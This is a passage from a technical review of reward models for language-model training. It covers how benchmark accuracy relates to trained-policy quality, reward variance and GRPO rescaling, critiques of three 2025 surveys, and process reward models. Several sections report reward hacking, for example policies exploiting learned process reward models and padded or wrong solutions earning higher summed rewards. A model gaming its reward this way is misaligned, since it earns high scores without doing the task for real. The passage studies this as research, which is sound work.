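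Accuracy on questions with checkable answers was a weaker predictor than accuracy on human votes, and maths was the best predictor of the five subjects. The one advantage of accuracy on checkable answers was that its correlation with the final scores stayed the same when the team adjusted those scores for style, such as length and formatting. The correlation for accuracy on human votes dropped slightly.

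RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome across nine reward models, which Frick's team had picked because they did well on RewardBench. The remaining differences between their scores may reflect noise or tuning to the benchmark. A test that included bad reward models could easily have given a positive correlation, so the result doesn't show that RewardBench is worse than useless.

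There are similar reasons for caution about the 0.77 correlation. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many combinations of measurement and subject, and the best of many candidates will look better than it really is. The test votes, the final votes and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. This design is sensible for a developer who wants to please Chatbot Arena's visitors, but the correlation therefore comes from a case in which the benchmark closely resembles the actual use.

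Even so, this is the best evidence that accuracy can predict the quality of a trained policy, though it applies to a particular kind of training. DPO in this form uses only the order in which the reward model ranks 16 ready-made responses, not the size of their scores, much as best-of-16 does. The team warns that PPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses during training, may need different qualities in a reward model.

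### Accurate scores that lie too close together

In PPO and similar methods, the size of the gap between scores does matter. Razin and colleagues worked out the consequences in March 2025. The quantity they study is the reward variance, which is calculated for one prompt from the policy's own responses:

V = average of (r(y) − r̄)²

Here r(y) is the score of a response y that the policy samples, and r̄ is the average of these scores. V is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. V depends on both the reward model and the policy, so no fixed list of responses can measure it for every policy.

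Their first theorem concerns how long training takes. Pick any amount by which the average true reward should rise. The time this takes is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is now the average over the training prompts at the start of training. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time by a factor of 10. The reason is that the gradient, which tells the optimizer how to change the policy, shrinks towards zero as V does. Razin's team had to rule out that the gradient recovers quickly after a few steps, and they show that it can't, because the quantities that control how fast the gradient changes are also close to zero.

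The proof assumes the policy turns its raw outputs (logits) into probabilities with the softmax function, as practically all language models do. It also assumes training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses. The theorem gives a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

The second theorem is that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it much faster. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but with only tiny gaps between the scores, while the inaccurate one gives a high score to one good response and gets nearly everything else wrong.

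This theorem needs a stronger assumption, that the policy is "tabular", meaning that every possible response has its own separate logit. Unlike a language model, a tabular policy that learns to prefer one good answer learns nothing about similar answers. The fast case is also fast only by comparison, because its training time is proportional to 1 divided by the starting probability of the good response, and any particular long text has a tiny probability. The theorem proves that accuracy alone doesn't determine which reward model trains a policy faster. Razin's team state explicitly that it doesn't show that accurate reward models tend to be bad for training.

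A small example shows the mechanism. A policy has three possible responses, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3. C is truly the best and A the worst. Model 1 gets all three pairs right but with small gaps. Model 2 puts A above B, so it gets one pair wrong. For a softmax policy, the gradient for the logit of a response is

p(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where p(y) is the response's probability. Model 1's average score is 0.51, so C's logit changes by 1/3 · (0.52 − 0.51) = 0.0033 with a step size of 1. Model 2's average is 0.367, so C's logit changes by 1/3 · (1 − 0.367) = 0.211.

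| Response | Model 1 score | Change in logit | Model 2 score | Change in logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (worst) | 0.50 | −0.0033 | 0.1 | −0.089 |
| B | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | −0.122 |
| C (best) | 0.52 | +0.0033 | 1 | +0.211 |

After this step, the probability of C has risen from 33.3% to 33.4% under model 1 and to 40.7% under model 2. Model 2, the less accurate reward model, pushes C up about 63 times as hard. It also mistakenly pushes B down harder than A, but this does little harm at this stage.

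Razin's team tested whether anything like this happens with real language models. They used ArmoRM as the gold model and Pythia-2.8B as the policy, which they trained with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale so that the variances would be comparable.

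| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the rise in the gold score after one pass through the training prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

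The negative correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses depends entirely on the artificial sixth model. This accuracy and the variance rank the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order, so without the sixth model both would have had the same rank correlation with the outcome. The experiment confirms that shrinking the gaps between rewards slows training. It provides much less evidence on whether developers comparing ordinary reward models need to consider variance as well as accuracy on the policy's own responses.

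The team also trained a policy directly on the unaltered gold scores, which are perfectly accurate by definition and had a variance of 0.256. In the first couple of passes, training with a learned reward model that had a higher variance raised the gold score faster than training on the gold scores. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score with less drift from the starting policy. So accuracy matters more, relative to variance, the longer training continues.

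In a second experiment, the team used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several different policies. The best reward model varied from policy to policy, as their third theorem predicts, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but because it was inaccurate, this didn't lead to a higher gold score.

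### What rescaling changes

Multiplying all of model 1's scores by 50 would spread them over a full point without changing their order. Part of the argument about variance therefore depends only on the scale of the scores. Razin's team removed this effect from their experiments by using a common scale, but some optimizers go further and rescale the scores separately for each prompt. The best-known is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In its original form, it samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

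In the example, the standard deviation is 0.008 for model 1 and 0.45 for model 2. After rescaling, the first step raises C's logit by 0.41 under model 1 and 0.47 under model 2, so model 2's 63-fold advantage almost disappears. Rescaling can even change which reward model is better for training. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1. Without rescaling, the first step improves the average true value by about 0.001 under model 1 and 0.05 under model 2. With rescaling, the improvements are about 0.14 and 0.11 (treating the step as small), so model 1, the accurate model, does better. After rescaling, the improvement depends on how closely the scores follow the true values across the policy's own responses, which is much closer to what accuracy measures.

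Several parts of the argument still hold after rescaling. Rescaling amplifies errors along with real differences. If each of model 1's scores can be off by 0.01, the errors are as large as the gaps between its scores, and after rescaling they affect the policy as strongly as real differences in quality. The same happens when all the sampled responses are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. Razin and colleagues note that a gradient estimated from samples may be mostly noise when the variance is low. In preliminary experiments, they found that multiplying the scores by a constant didn't change their results.

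Rescaling also can't help when the policy never writes the response that the reward model scores highly. If all the sampled responses have the same score, the standard deviation of the scores is zero and there is no difference to enlarge. This situation underlies the third theorem, in which a reward model suits one policy but not another that gives the highly scored response almost no probability.

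The KL penalty also makes the reward's scale matter, because the ideal policy depends on the reward divided by the penalty weight β. With β at 0.05 and no rescaling, the ideal policy under model 1 gives C a probability of only about 40%, and longer training would not raise it. Under model 2, the ideal policy writes C almost every time. A low reward variance can therefore limit how good the policy eventually gets, as well as how fast it improves. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) point out in *PoEM* that their GRPO and DPO training discards the reward's scale, so a policy moves about as far from its starting point whatever that scale was.

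None of this affects methods that use only the order of the scores, such as best-of-N and the DPO training in Frick's experiment, which used the reward model only to rank 16 responses. The correlation of 0.77 in that experiment therefore doesn't contradict Razin's theorems. A developer who plans to use PPO also can't use that correlation to judge whether a reward model's scores are far enough apart on the responses the policy writes.

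## General surveys of reward models, 2024 to 2025

By the end of October 2024, three groups had compared the accuracy of reward models with the quality of the resulting policies, and their findings were mixed. Later surveys had good reason to report these findings, because many people first come across RewardBench and similar benchmarks in a survey. Three surveys appeared in spring 2025. In April, Zhong and colleagues published one devoted to reward models. In May, *Sailing AI by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) reviewed the many ways a language model can learn from rewards, and *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers design rewards.

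Five questions help to establish how far a survey connects accuracy to policies:

1. Do its authors cite the studies that compare accuracy with policy quality?
2. Do they report what those studies found?
3. Do they measure anything themselves?
4. Do they compare reward models by benchmark score?
5. What evaluation do they advise?

The first two are separate because authors can cite a study for something other than its main result. For the spring 2025 surveys, the answers are:

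| Survey | Cites the studies | Reports the findings | Own measurements | Compares by benchmark score | Evaluation advised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | Wen's and Frick's | No | None | Once, for implicit reward models | Broader, more varied benchmarks |
| Wu | Frick's | No | None | No | Rigorous and diverse benchmarks |
| Ji and colleagues | No | No | None | No | None |

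None of the three surveys includes a leaderboard, so it would be unfair to say they treat the benchmark score as the goal. The two that discuss benchmarks mostly describe how much each benchmark covers, such as the number of subjects, scenarios or error types, and say little about what a high score predicts.

An earlier review, *RLHF Deciphered* by Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, came out in April 2024, a month after RewardBench and six months before the first of these experiments, so the first two questions don't apply to it. It examines the assumptions behind the reward model, including that a single number can express what people want. The weaknesses it discusses are wrong generalization to new responses, misspecification (the model's form can't represent the real preferences) and sparse feedback (one score for a whole response). It also considers how these weaknesses affect the trained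 language model, though nobody had yet measured how well benchmark accuracy predicts the result.

### From preference data to use

Zhong's team call their survey the first comprehensive one to focus on reward models for language models, and they wrote it for beginners. It covers collecting preferences, building reward models, and using them.

Preferences can come from people or from other language models. To reduce the number of human labels they need, some developers use active learning, which selects the comparisons expected to improve the reward model most. Others keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of response the policy now writes. This addresses the problem the Math-Shepherd team ran into when their reward model stopped being useful for selecting answers from the policy it had improved. Some researchers use an existing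 language model to score responses during reinforcement learning instead of training a reward model. Zhong's team point out that this avoids the mismatch between the policy's responses and a reward model's training data.

The survey divides reward models into discriminative, generative and implicit ones, following the RewardBench paper and another paper from 2024. It further divides discriminative models into those that score a single response, those that compare two responses, and those that give several scores, for example one for each quality that matters. It treats the distinction between outcome and process reward models separately.

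This part contains the survey's one comparison by benchmark score. Zhong's team write, citing RewardBench, that implicit methods generally do worse than explicit ones at reward modelling. The claim is carefully worded and doesn't imply that DPO, the best-known implicit method, trains worse policies, though a beginner could easily read it that way. Developers normally use DPO for the policy it produces and don't need its implicit reward model. In experiments Malik's team published two months later, a DPO policy did about as well as policies trained by PPO with high-scoring reward models.

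The survey lists three uses for a reward model: selecting training data, training the policy, and choosing or guiding outputs at inference, when the finished model answers users. In data selection, a reward model ranks responses, and developers fine-tune the policy on the best ones or build preference pairs for DPO. Frick's team used their nine reward models in this way. Only some of the three uses depend on more than the order of the scores. Zhong's team list methods under each use but don't discuss whether one reward model can be good at all three, although Wen's team had already found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results.

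Zhong's team cover ensembles in one paragraph of an appendix, calling them a classic way to reduce over-optimization. They cite Coste's and Ramé's teams, along with a version that uses LoRA adapters to save compute. The paragraph leaves out the main objection, published by Eisenstein's team in 2023, that members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake. It also counts the system in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) as an ensemble, although that system's reward models score different qualities (relevance, factual accuracy and completeness). Coste's team treat disagreement as a sign of error in their cautious rules, but a relevance model and a completeness model can disagree when both are right.

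### Evidence cited without its results

Zhong et al. open their survey's section on benchmarks by warning that errors in a reward model can harm the final policy, citing Frick et al. and Wen et al. They add that the most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy with it and see how the policy performs, but that this is very expensive.

The section goes on to describe what RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB, ProcessBench and PRMBench contain. It also describes PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), the benchmark that Frick's team built from their experiment. Zhong's team mention that this work included a full RLHF run, but they don't give its outcome. A beginner therefore doesn't learn that accuracy on human votes tracked the quality of the nine policies fairly well, or that RewardBench scores did not.

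The survey cites Wen's paper twice more, in a passage on over-optimization and in an appendix on robustness. The appendix mentions that Wen's team rewrote test prompts to see how the wording affected accuracy. Neither passage reports the correlations the team measured, or its finding that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies. The appendix does name correlation with downstream tasks as one aspect of evaluating a reward model, but it gives no figure and doesn't say which benchmarks do well by this standard.

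The clearest omission concerns RMB. Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that RMB correlates positively with downstream results, and the Fudan NLP Lab's conference slides on RMB add that RewardBench correlates poorly. Neither survey mentions RMB's correlation. Zhong's team mention its scenarios and its discussion of how earlier benchmarks fail to generalize, while Wu mentions only that it covers 49 scenarios. Zhong's team likely knew of the correlation, since Wei Shen of Fudan University, a joint first author of their survey, is probably the Wei Shen listed among RMB's authors.

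Zhong's team also say that reward models are hard to assess independently because their evaluation is often tied to the policy trained with them. This is a fair complaint if the aim is a repeatable test, but a reward model's quality does depend partly on the policy. Razin's team had proved a month earlier that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another, and Malik's team later saw results drop when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. Even with good test pairs, a score computed without the policy can't show either effect.

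The passage on over-optimization mixes up two problems. Zhong's team describe it as tuning a reward model too hard to a narrow measure, such as accuracy on a single fixed benchmark, after which a policy trained with that reward model exploits its errors. But over-optimization also occurred in Gao's experiments, where nobody tuned the reward models to a benchmark. Both problems exist, and in both a substitute measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure. A developer who suspects that a reward model was tuned to a benchmark should test it on fresh data. To deal with over-optimization by the policy, the developer should monitor the policy with an independent judge and stop the training in time.

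Zhong's team recommend more dynamic tests that cover more aspects, and benchmarks that can detect biases towards length and format. This advice is sensible, but a broader benchmark is not necessarily more predictive, and they don't advise anyone to check a new benchmark against trained policies the way Frick's team did.

### A reversed sign and a false choice

The April 2025 version contains two slips that could confuse the beginners it is meant for. An appendix gives the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the better response, y_w, to the worse one, y_l, as

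P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y_w) − r(y_l)))

The difference should have a minus sign before it. With scores of 2 for the better response and 1 for the worse, the correct formula gives 0.73, while this one gives 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 0.27. Under this formula, the higher a response scores, the less likely people are to prefer it. Training a reward model with this version as the loss would teach it to give its highest scores to the rejected responses, and best-of-N would then pick the worst response available. The appendix's next formula, the training objective, has the right sign, so this is a misprint rather than a misunderstanding.

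The survey's second slip is to treat mixture-of-experts and the Bradley-Terry model as alternatives, listing as an open question whether the first is better. A mixture of experts is an architecture in which a gate sets how much each of several specialized parts of a network contributes to a given answer. The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about how scores relate to preferences. A developer can use both at once. The reward model ArmoRM, for example, scores several qualities and weighs them with a gating layer that was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

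Zhong's team answer their own question by saying that mixtures of experts scale well and select the right expert for each situation. That may be a reason to prefer a mixture to a single network, but it is irrelevant to the Bradley-Terry model.

Because the Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores put all three pairs in the right order. A mixture of experts that ends in a single score has the same limitation. The alternative is to model the preference between two responses directly. The same appendix briefly mentions a method of this kind, Nash learning, but doesn't connect it to cyclic preferences.

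### One framework for every kind of reward

Wu's survey is broader and counts any signal about the quality of an output as a reward, whether it comes from a trained model, a fixed rule, a tool such as a compiler, or a set of preference pairs. Wu sorts methods mainly by when the reward acts, and includes a stage that is not among the three uses Zhong's team list. In this stage, a second model can criticize the language model's finished answer and send it back for revision. The critic is useful if its comments lead to a better second attempt, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. CriticBench, one of the benchmarks Wu covers, does test whether a critique identifies the error and whether it helps to correct it.

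The wide definition makes the term "implicit reward" ambiguous. Zhong's team uses it for a reward derived from the policy's own probabilities, as in DPO, while Wu uses it for any reward signal contained in the training data. The later conference version, *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (Wu, 2025), states that this includes data that an ordinary reward model helped to select. Frick's experiment would then count as training with implicit rewards, because the policies learned from preference pairs, even though the nine training runs differed only in the reward model that ranked the responses. A reader using this scheme to find evidence on reward models could therefore miss Frick's experiment, in which human voters judged the results.

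GRPO itself removes only the value model of PPO, although Wu also writes that it avoids both the value model and the reward model. The value model estimates how much reward to expect, so that PPO can tell whether a response did better or worse than expected. GRPO uses the group average instead, but it still needs a score for each response. In DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, the scores came from rules that checked the answer and its format. In DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an earlier model from the same company, they came from a trained reward model, as Wu reports later in the survey.

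Wu repeats this mistaken statement in the conference version. A developer could conclude from it that after switching from PPO to GRPO they no longer have to worry about errors in the reward model, but those errors affect the policy under either algorithm.

The benchmark section of the May version covers 23 benchmarks, including ones for images, for several languages and for answers based on retrieved documents. It describes PPE last, in two sentences. According to Wu, PPE evaluates reward models indirectly, by measuring the language models trained with them. This describes the experiment Frick's team used to choose PPE's measurements, not the final benchmark. PPE scores a reward model on existing responses, much as RewardBench does, so users don't have to train a language model. Someone who relied on Wu's description would probably reject PPE as too expensive and choose a benchmark with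 less evidence to support it.

The conference version appeared in November 2025, five months after Malik's team published their comparison of selection and PPO. It keeps the taxonomy and the methods in the main text and moves the benchmarks to an appendix, quite possibly because of page limits. Someone who reads only the main text therefore gets a detailed account of how to learn from a reward but very little on how to tell whether the reward is good.

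### Reward design as a prescription

Ji and colleagues compare alignment to medicine. The language model is the patient, feedback on its outputs is the diagnosis, the reward is the prescription, and optimization is the treatment. The comparison includes no step for evaluating the model after optimization, and the May 2025 version of the paper has no section on evaluation. It does not cite RewardBench or the studies by Wen's and Frick's teams. A table in the appendix classifies earlier work by feedback source, optimization method and reward type, but not by how the researchers evaluated the resulting policies.

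Ji and colleagues list two policy failures among the main challenges in their survey. In reward hacking, the policy exploits weaknesses in the reward, and in mode collapse, it gives nearly the same answer every time. They don't discuss how a developer could predict which reward models will cause these failures.

One method they describe shows why this gap matters. Some preference datasets record how much better the chosen response is, as well as which one it is. The developers of Llama 2's reward models used this information by adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss:

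loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − α · m)

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), m is larger when the chosen response is much better, and α sets the weight of m. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31. With α · m equal to 1, the loss rises to 0.69, and training continues to push the scores apart even though their order is already right. If the margin is small for responses of similar quality and large for clearly different ones, the score gaps should come to reflect differences in quality.

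Ji and colleagues explain how the margin affects the scores and then discuss ranking losses, but they report no results for the margin's effect on accuracy or policies. A better spread of scores could help a policy trained with PPO without raising pairwise accuracy. Training policies with and without the margin would test this.

Ji and colleagues also differ from the other two surveys on where the field is going. They describe a movement from hand-written rules to learned rewards and mixtures of the two, and from reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO that don't use it. Zhong's team and Wu, writing at almost the same time, report that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards was on the rise, largely because of DeepSeek-R1. Ji and colleagues' account fits 2023 and 2024 fairly well, when DPO and its many variants appeared, but for reasoning models it was already out of date in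 May 2025. They praise the newer methods for being more stable, efficient and scalable, which are good reasons to use them but don't show that the resulting policy is better.

The May version's references need checking. Several works on rule-based rewards list authors such as "Doe, J." and no place of publication, and look like placeholders. Four entries have the same preprint number, including those for DPO and Gao's paper on over-optimization. The first part of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* appears twice, with different lists of authors. One entry credits Cobbe and colleagues with a 2021 paper on process reward models, but Cobbe's team was training verifiers on final answers at that time. The survey's explanations of the Bradley-Terry loss and DPO are standard and remain sound without these entries, but its history of rule-based rewards relies mostly on them.

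The journal version, *A survey of progress in LLM alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), makes evaluation one of its main topics, whereas the May 2025 version had no section on it. According to the abstract, the review is organized around four questions, and the fourth is how researchers assess rewards. The abstract mentions benchmarks that test robustness, generalization, safety and "downstream impact".

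Like "downstream performance", however, "downstream impact" can refer to the responses a reward model selects as well as to the policies it trains.

### Evaluation in deep reinforcement learning

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey presented at IJCAI, covers the broader field of reinforcement learning with neural networks, whose best-known successes include the Go program AlphaGo as well as language models. The survey includes methods for evaluating reward models. Researchers in this broader field have worked on the problem for longer, and in many games and simulated robot tasks they know the true reward, so they can check a learned one against it.

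*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* by Gleave and colleagues (2020), who tried to predict policy quality without training a policy. They object to judging a learned reward by the policy it produces, because the optimizer may have caused a bad policy, and because a reward that works in one environment can fail in a slightly different one. Their alternative, EPIC, measures the distance between two reward functions after removing differences that can't change the best policy, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. They proved that a small distance limits how much worse the best policy for one reward can score on the other reward than that reward's own best policy. In experiments, the distance also predicted how well training went.

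The language-model surveys lack this kind of link between policy quality and a measurement that takes little compute, but the link doesn't apply directly to language models. EPIC requires a true reward for comparison, and nobody has one for helpful answers or good summaries. It also doesn't account for the scale of the rewards. With the KL penalty that developers use for language models, doubling every score changes which policy is best, so two reward functions at an EPIC distance of zero can still produce different policies.

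### How much to expect of a survey

Zhong's team wrote their survey as an overview for beginners, and a survey that covers hundreds of papers can give most of them only a sentence or two. For readers who want to know which methods exist and what to read about each, a good classification is more useful than a discussion of correlation coefficients.

The timing also counts in the surveys' favour. When Zhong's team published in April 2025, the three studies of October 2024 were six months old and Razin's theorems had been out for a month. The evidence available then came from studies of nine or ten reward models each, and these disagreed about how much accuracy matters, so a careful author might have preferred to wait. Malik's much larger comparison came in June 2025, after all three spring surveys.

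This defence explains why nobody gave a firm verdict on benchmark accuracy in spring 2025, but not why Zhong's team cited two of the studies and left out their results. A single sentence saying that the results were mixed would have been enough. Beginners need that sentence more than experts do, because they are the most likely to pick a reward model from the top of a leaderboard.

Ji and colleagues' survey has the least on evaluation, but it is less misleading than Zhong and colleagues' survey about what a benchmark can predict. Ji and colleagues recommend no benchmark in their May version, so they don't give readers a false idea of what one can predict. Zhong and colleagues say that training a policy is the proper test but takes too many resources, then list less demanding tests. Most readers will assume that these are good substitutes.

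## Process rewards put to use in search and training, 2025 to 2026

The studies that compared accuracy with policy quality all used reward models that score complete responses, so they do not show whether a process reward model (PRM) that finds errors well also produces better policies. Later work answers only part of that question. PRMs that find more errors generally choose better solutions too, though the gains are small and the order sometimes reverses. Several teams also report that a policy trained on process and outcome rewards together beats one trained on outcome rewards alone, usually by a few points. But none of them trained the same policy with a range of PRMs to test whether the PRM that found errors best produced the best policy.

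### Labels from completions, a judge and people

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that Alibaba's Qwen team, which also built ProcessBench, had in developing a PRM. The team began by using Math-Shepherd's method on a larger scale, with about 500,000 problems and eight completions from every step. The resulting PRMs were worse than a majority vote at choosing among eight solutions, and much worse at finding errors than a PRM trained on the smaller PRM800K dataset.

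The team then compared three sources of step labels: sampled completions, a language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) that judged each step, and the human labels in PRM800K. The completions and the judge labelled the same 860,000 samples. Each PRM chose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy on seven sets of problems, and also took the ProcessBench test:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Correct choices from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
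| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (the team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

A majority vote scored 66.2%, and a perfect selector would have scored 74.7%. Apart from the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data, the PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The reversal is smaller than it looks, because the other three PRMs differ by 16 points at finding errors but by only 1 point at selection. About two thirds of that 1 point comes from one set of problems, Minerva Math.

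Zhang's team still have a good explanation for why the two tests can disagree. Best-of-N checks only the final answer. If a solution reaches the right answer through a false step, a PRM that detects the step gives the solution a lower score and may choose one with a wrong answer instead. Missing the step doesn't hurt a PRM's Best-of-N result. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind, and the team's results imply that the Math-Shepherd PRM found the error in about 14% of them and a PRM trained on PRM800K in about 33%.

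Some PRMs also behave much like outcome reward models. Four of the public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so the score for the answer often determines which solution is selected.

To fix this, the team kept a training sample only if the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels (a step counts as correct if any completion succeeds) worked clearly better than soft ones, though the difference had been small before filtering.

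The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose correctly 67.6% of the time, 1.4 points better than a majority vote. The 72-billion version allows a direct comparison with an outcome reward model of the same size:

| Reward model | Correct choices from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (outcome) | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process) | 69.3% | 78.3 |

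Doubling the F1 score came with a gain of 0.4 points in selection. Across all 11 PRMs in the paper, the rank correlation between the two measures works out to 0.53, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Zhang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test, neither of which involves training a policy.

### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out

*DeepSeek-R1*, also from January 2025, gives three reasons for not using PRMs in large-scale training. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned PRM ends up exploiting it, so developers have to keep retraining the PRM, which takes compute and complicates the process. The DeepSeek team accepted that PRMs help to rerank solutions and guide a search, but thought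 the benefit too small to justify the added compute in reinforcement learning.

The team reported its experience but gave no scores for a policy trained with a PRM, and it cautioned that the approach might still work for others. Zhang's results support the complaint about automatic labels. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, learned preference rewards were added to the rule-based ones only at the last stage, when the policy could already reason well.

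R1's success suggested that a policy might learn to judge steps without step labels. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng et al., 2025) found that problem-solving and step-judging ability improved together during training on final answers. Existing PRMs did worse than a majority vote at choosing among solutions from R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. Selection improved when the models scored their own solutions, but on hard problems fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were correct.

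Some of Zhang's figures support the same conclusion. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored 71.5 on ProcessBench when prompted to find the error, close to the 73.5 scored by the team's own 7-billion-parameter PRM. This weakens the case for training a separate PRM, but rewarding steps may still be justified because a reasoning model could supply the step scores.

### Summed rewards and padded solutions

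How easily a policy can exploit a PRM depends partly on how the training combines the step scores. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards. If each step scores between 0 and 1, almost any extra step raises the total, as in this invented example of three solutions to one problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, three steps | 0.9 three times | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
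| The same, plus five restatements | 0.9 eight times | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, with nine harmless steps | 0.9 nine times, 0.1 once | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

The wrong solution has the highest sum. GRPO, the algorithm used for R1, rescales the sums within the group to −1.39, +0.49 and +0.91, so training would make the short correct solution less probable and the long wrong one more probable. Averaging removes the reward for padding, but it also reduces the effect of the error, so the wrong solution scores only 0.08 below the correct ones. Using the minimum gives rescaled rewards of +0.71 for each correct solution and −1.41 for the wrong one.

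*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes using the minimum in a method called PURE. In its experiments, a policy trained on PRM scores alone performed about as well as one trained on verifiable rewards, in 30% of the training steps. When a few checks against known answers were added, it performed better than the policy trained on verifiable rewards. This direct evidence from trained policies suggests that a PRM's main advantage over an answer check is faster training.

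In the example, the minimum gives the padded solution the same reward as the short one, and the paper notes that current PRMs can't recognize endless repetition as a fault. Solutions that wrongly received high rewards could make the training collapse. The minimum is also sensitive to a PRM's own mistakes. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, a flawless 20-step solution has a 64% chance of receiving at least one such score. The paper concludes that developers need to keep updating the PRM as the policy changes, an expense DeepSeek's team wanted to avoid.

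Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards deal with padding differently, by scoring each step on how much it changes the chance of success. If that chance rises from 0.375 at the start of a solution to 1 at the end, the rewards add up to 0.625 however many steps the solution has, so the policy can't increase the total by adding steps.

But this total depends only on how the solution starts and ends, much like an outcome reward, so the benefit has to come from crediting the right steps. Setlur's team therefore estimate the chance of success with a separate "prover" policy, which may be better at showing which steps helped. They report that, compared with an outcome reward model, progress rewards made reinforcement learning 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient and over 6% more accurate, and made search over 8% more accurate.

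### Process rewards without step labels

The implicit reward models of *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* avoid DeepSeek's labelling problem. PRIME, a 2025 training method, uses them in reinforcement learning. It keeps updating the implicit reward model on the policy's latest solutions, using labels from an answer check, so retraining doesn't require new step labels. PRIME's developers report that it needed about 40% as many training steps as outcome rewards alone to reach the same training reward.

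Implicit PRMs do poorly on the usual tests. Two from PRIME's developers, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, scored about 31 on ProcessBench in Zhang's comparison. When used to select answers, they chose correctly only about 62% of the time, the worst result of any PRM there. A developer choosing a PRM by either test would have rejected them. PRIME's results suggest that a reward model that is updated along with the policy may be useful in training even if it would do badly on a fixed test.

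Meta's Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, gets step scores from an ordinary preference reward model. Such a model normally learns from its score at the last token only, and its scores before that are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

0.01 · Σ (rₖ − r_final)² + 0.1 · Σ (rₖ₋₁ − rₖ)²

Here rₖ is the score after token k. The first penalty pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls each score towards the next. Training treats the final score and the next score as fixed targets, so the penalties change only the earlier scores. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at comparing responses by their first halves alone rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on complete responses barely changed. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter version trained on maths scored 44.9, against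 43.2 for the best implicit PRM trained on the same data.

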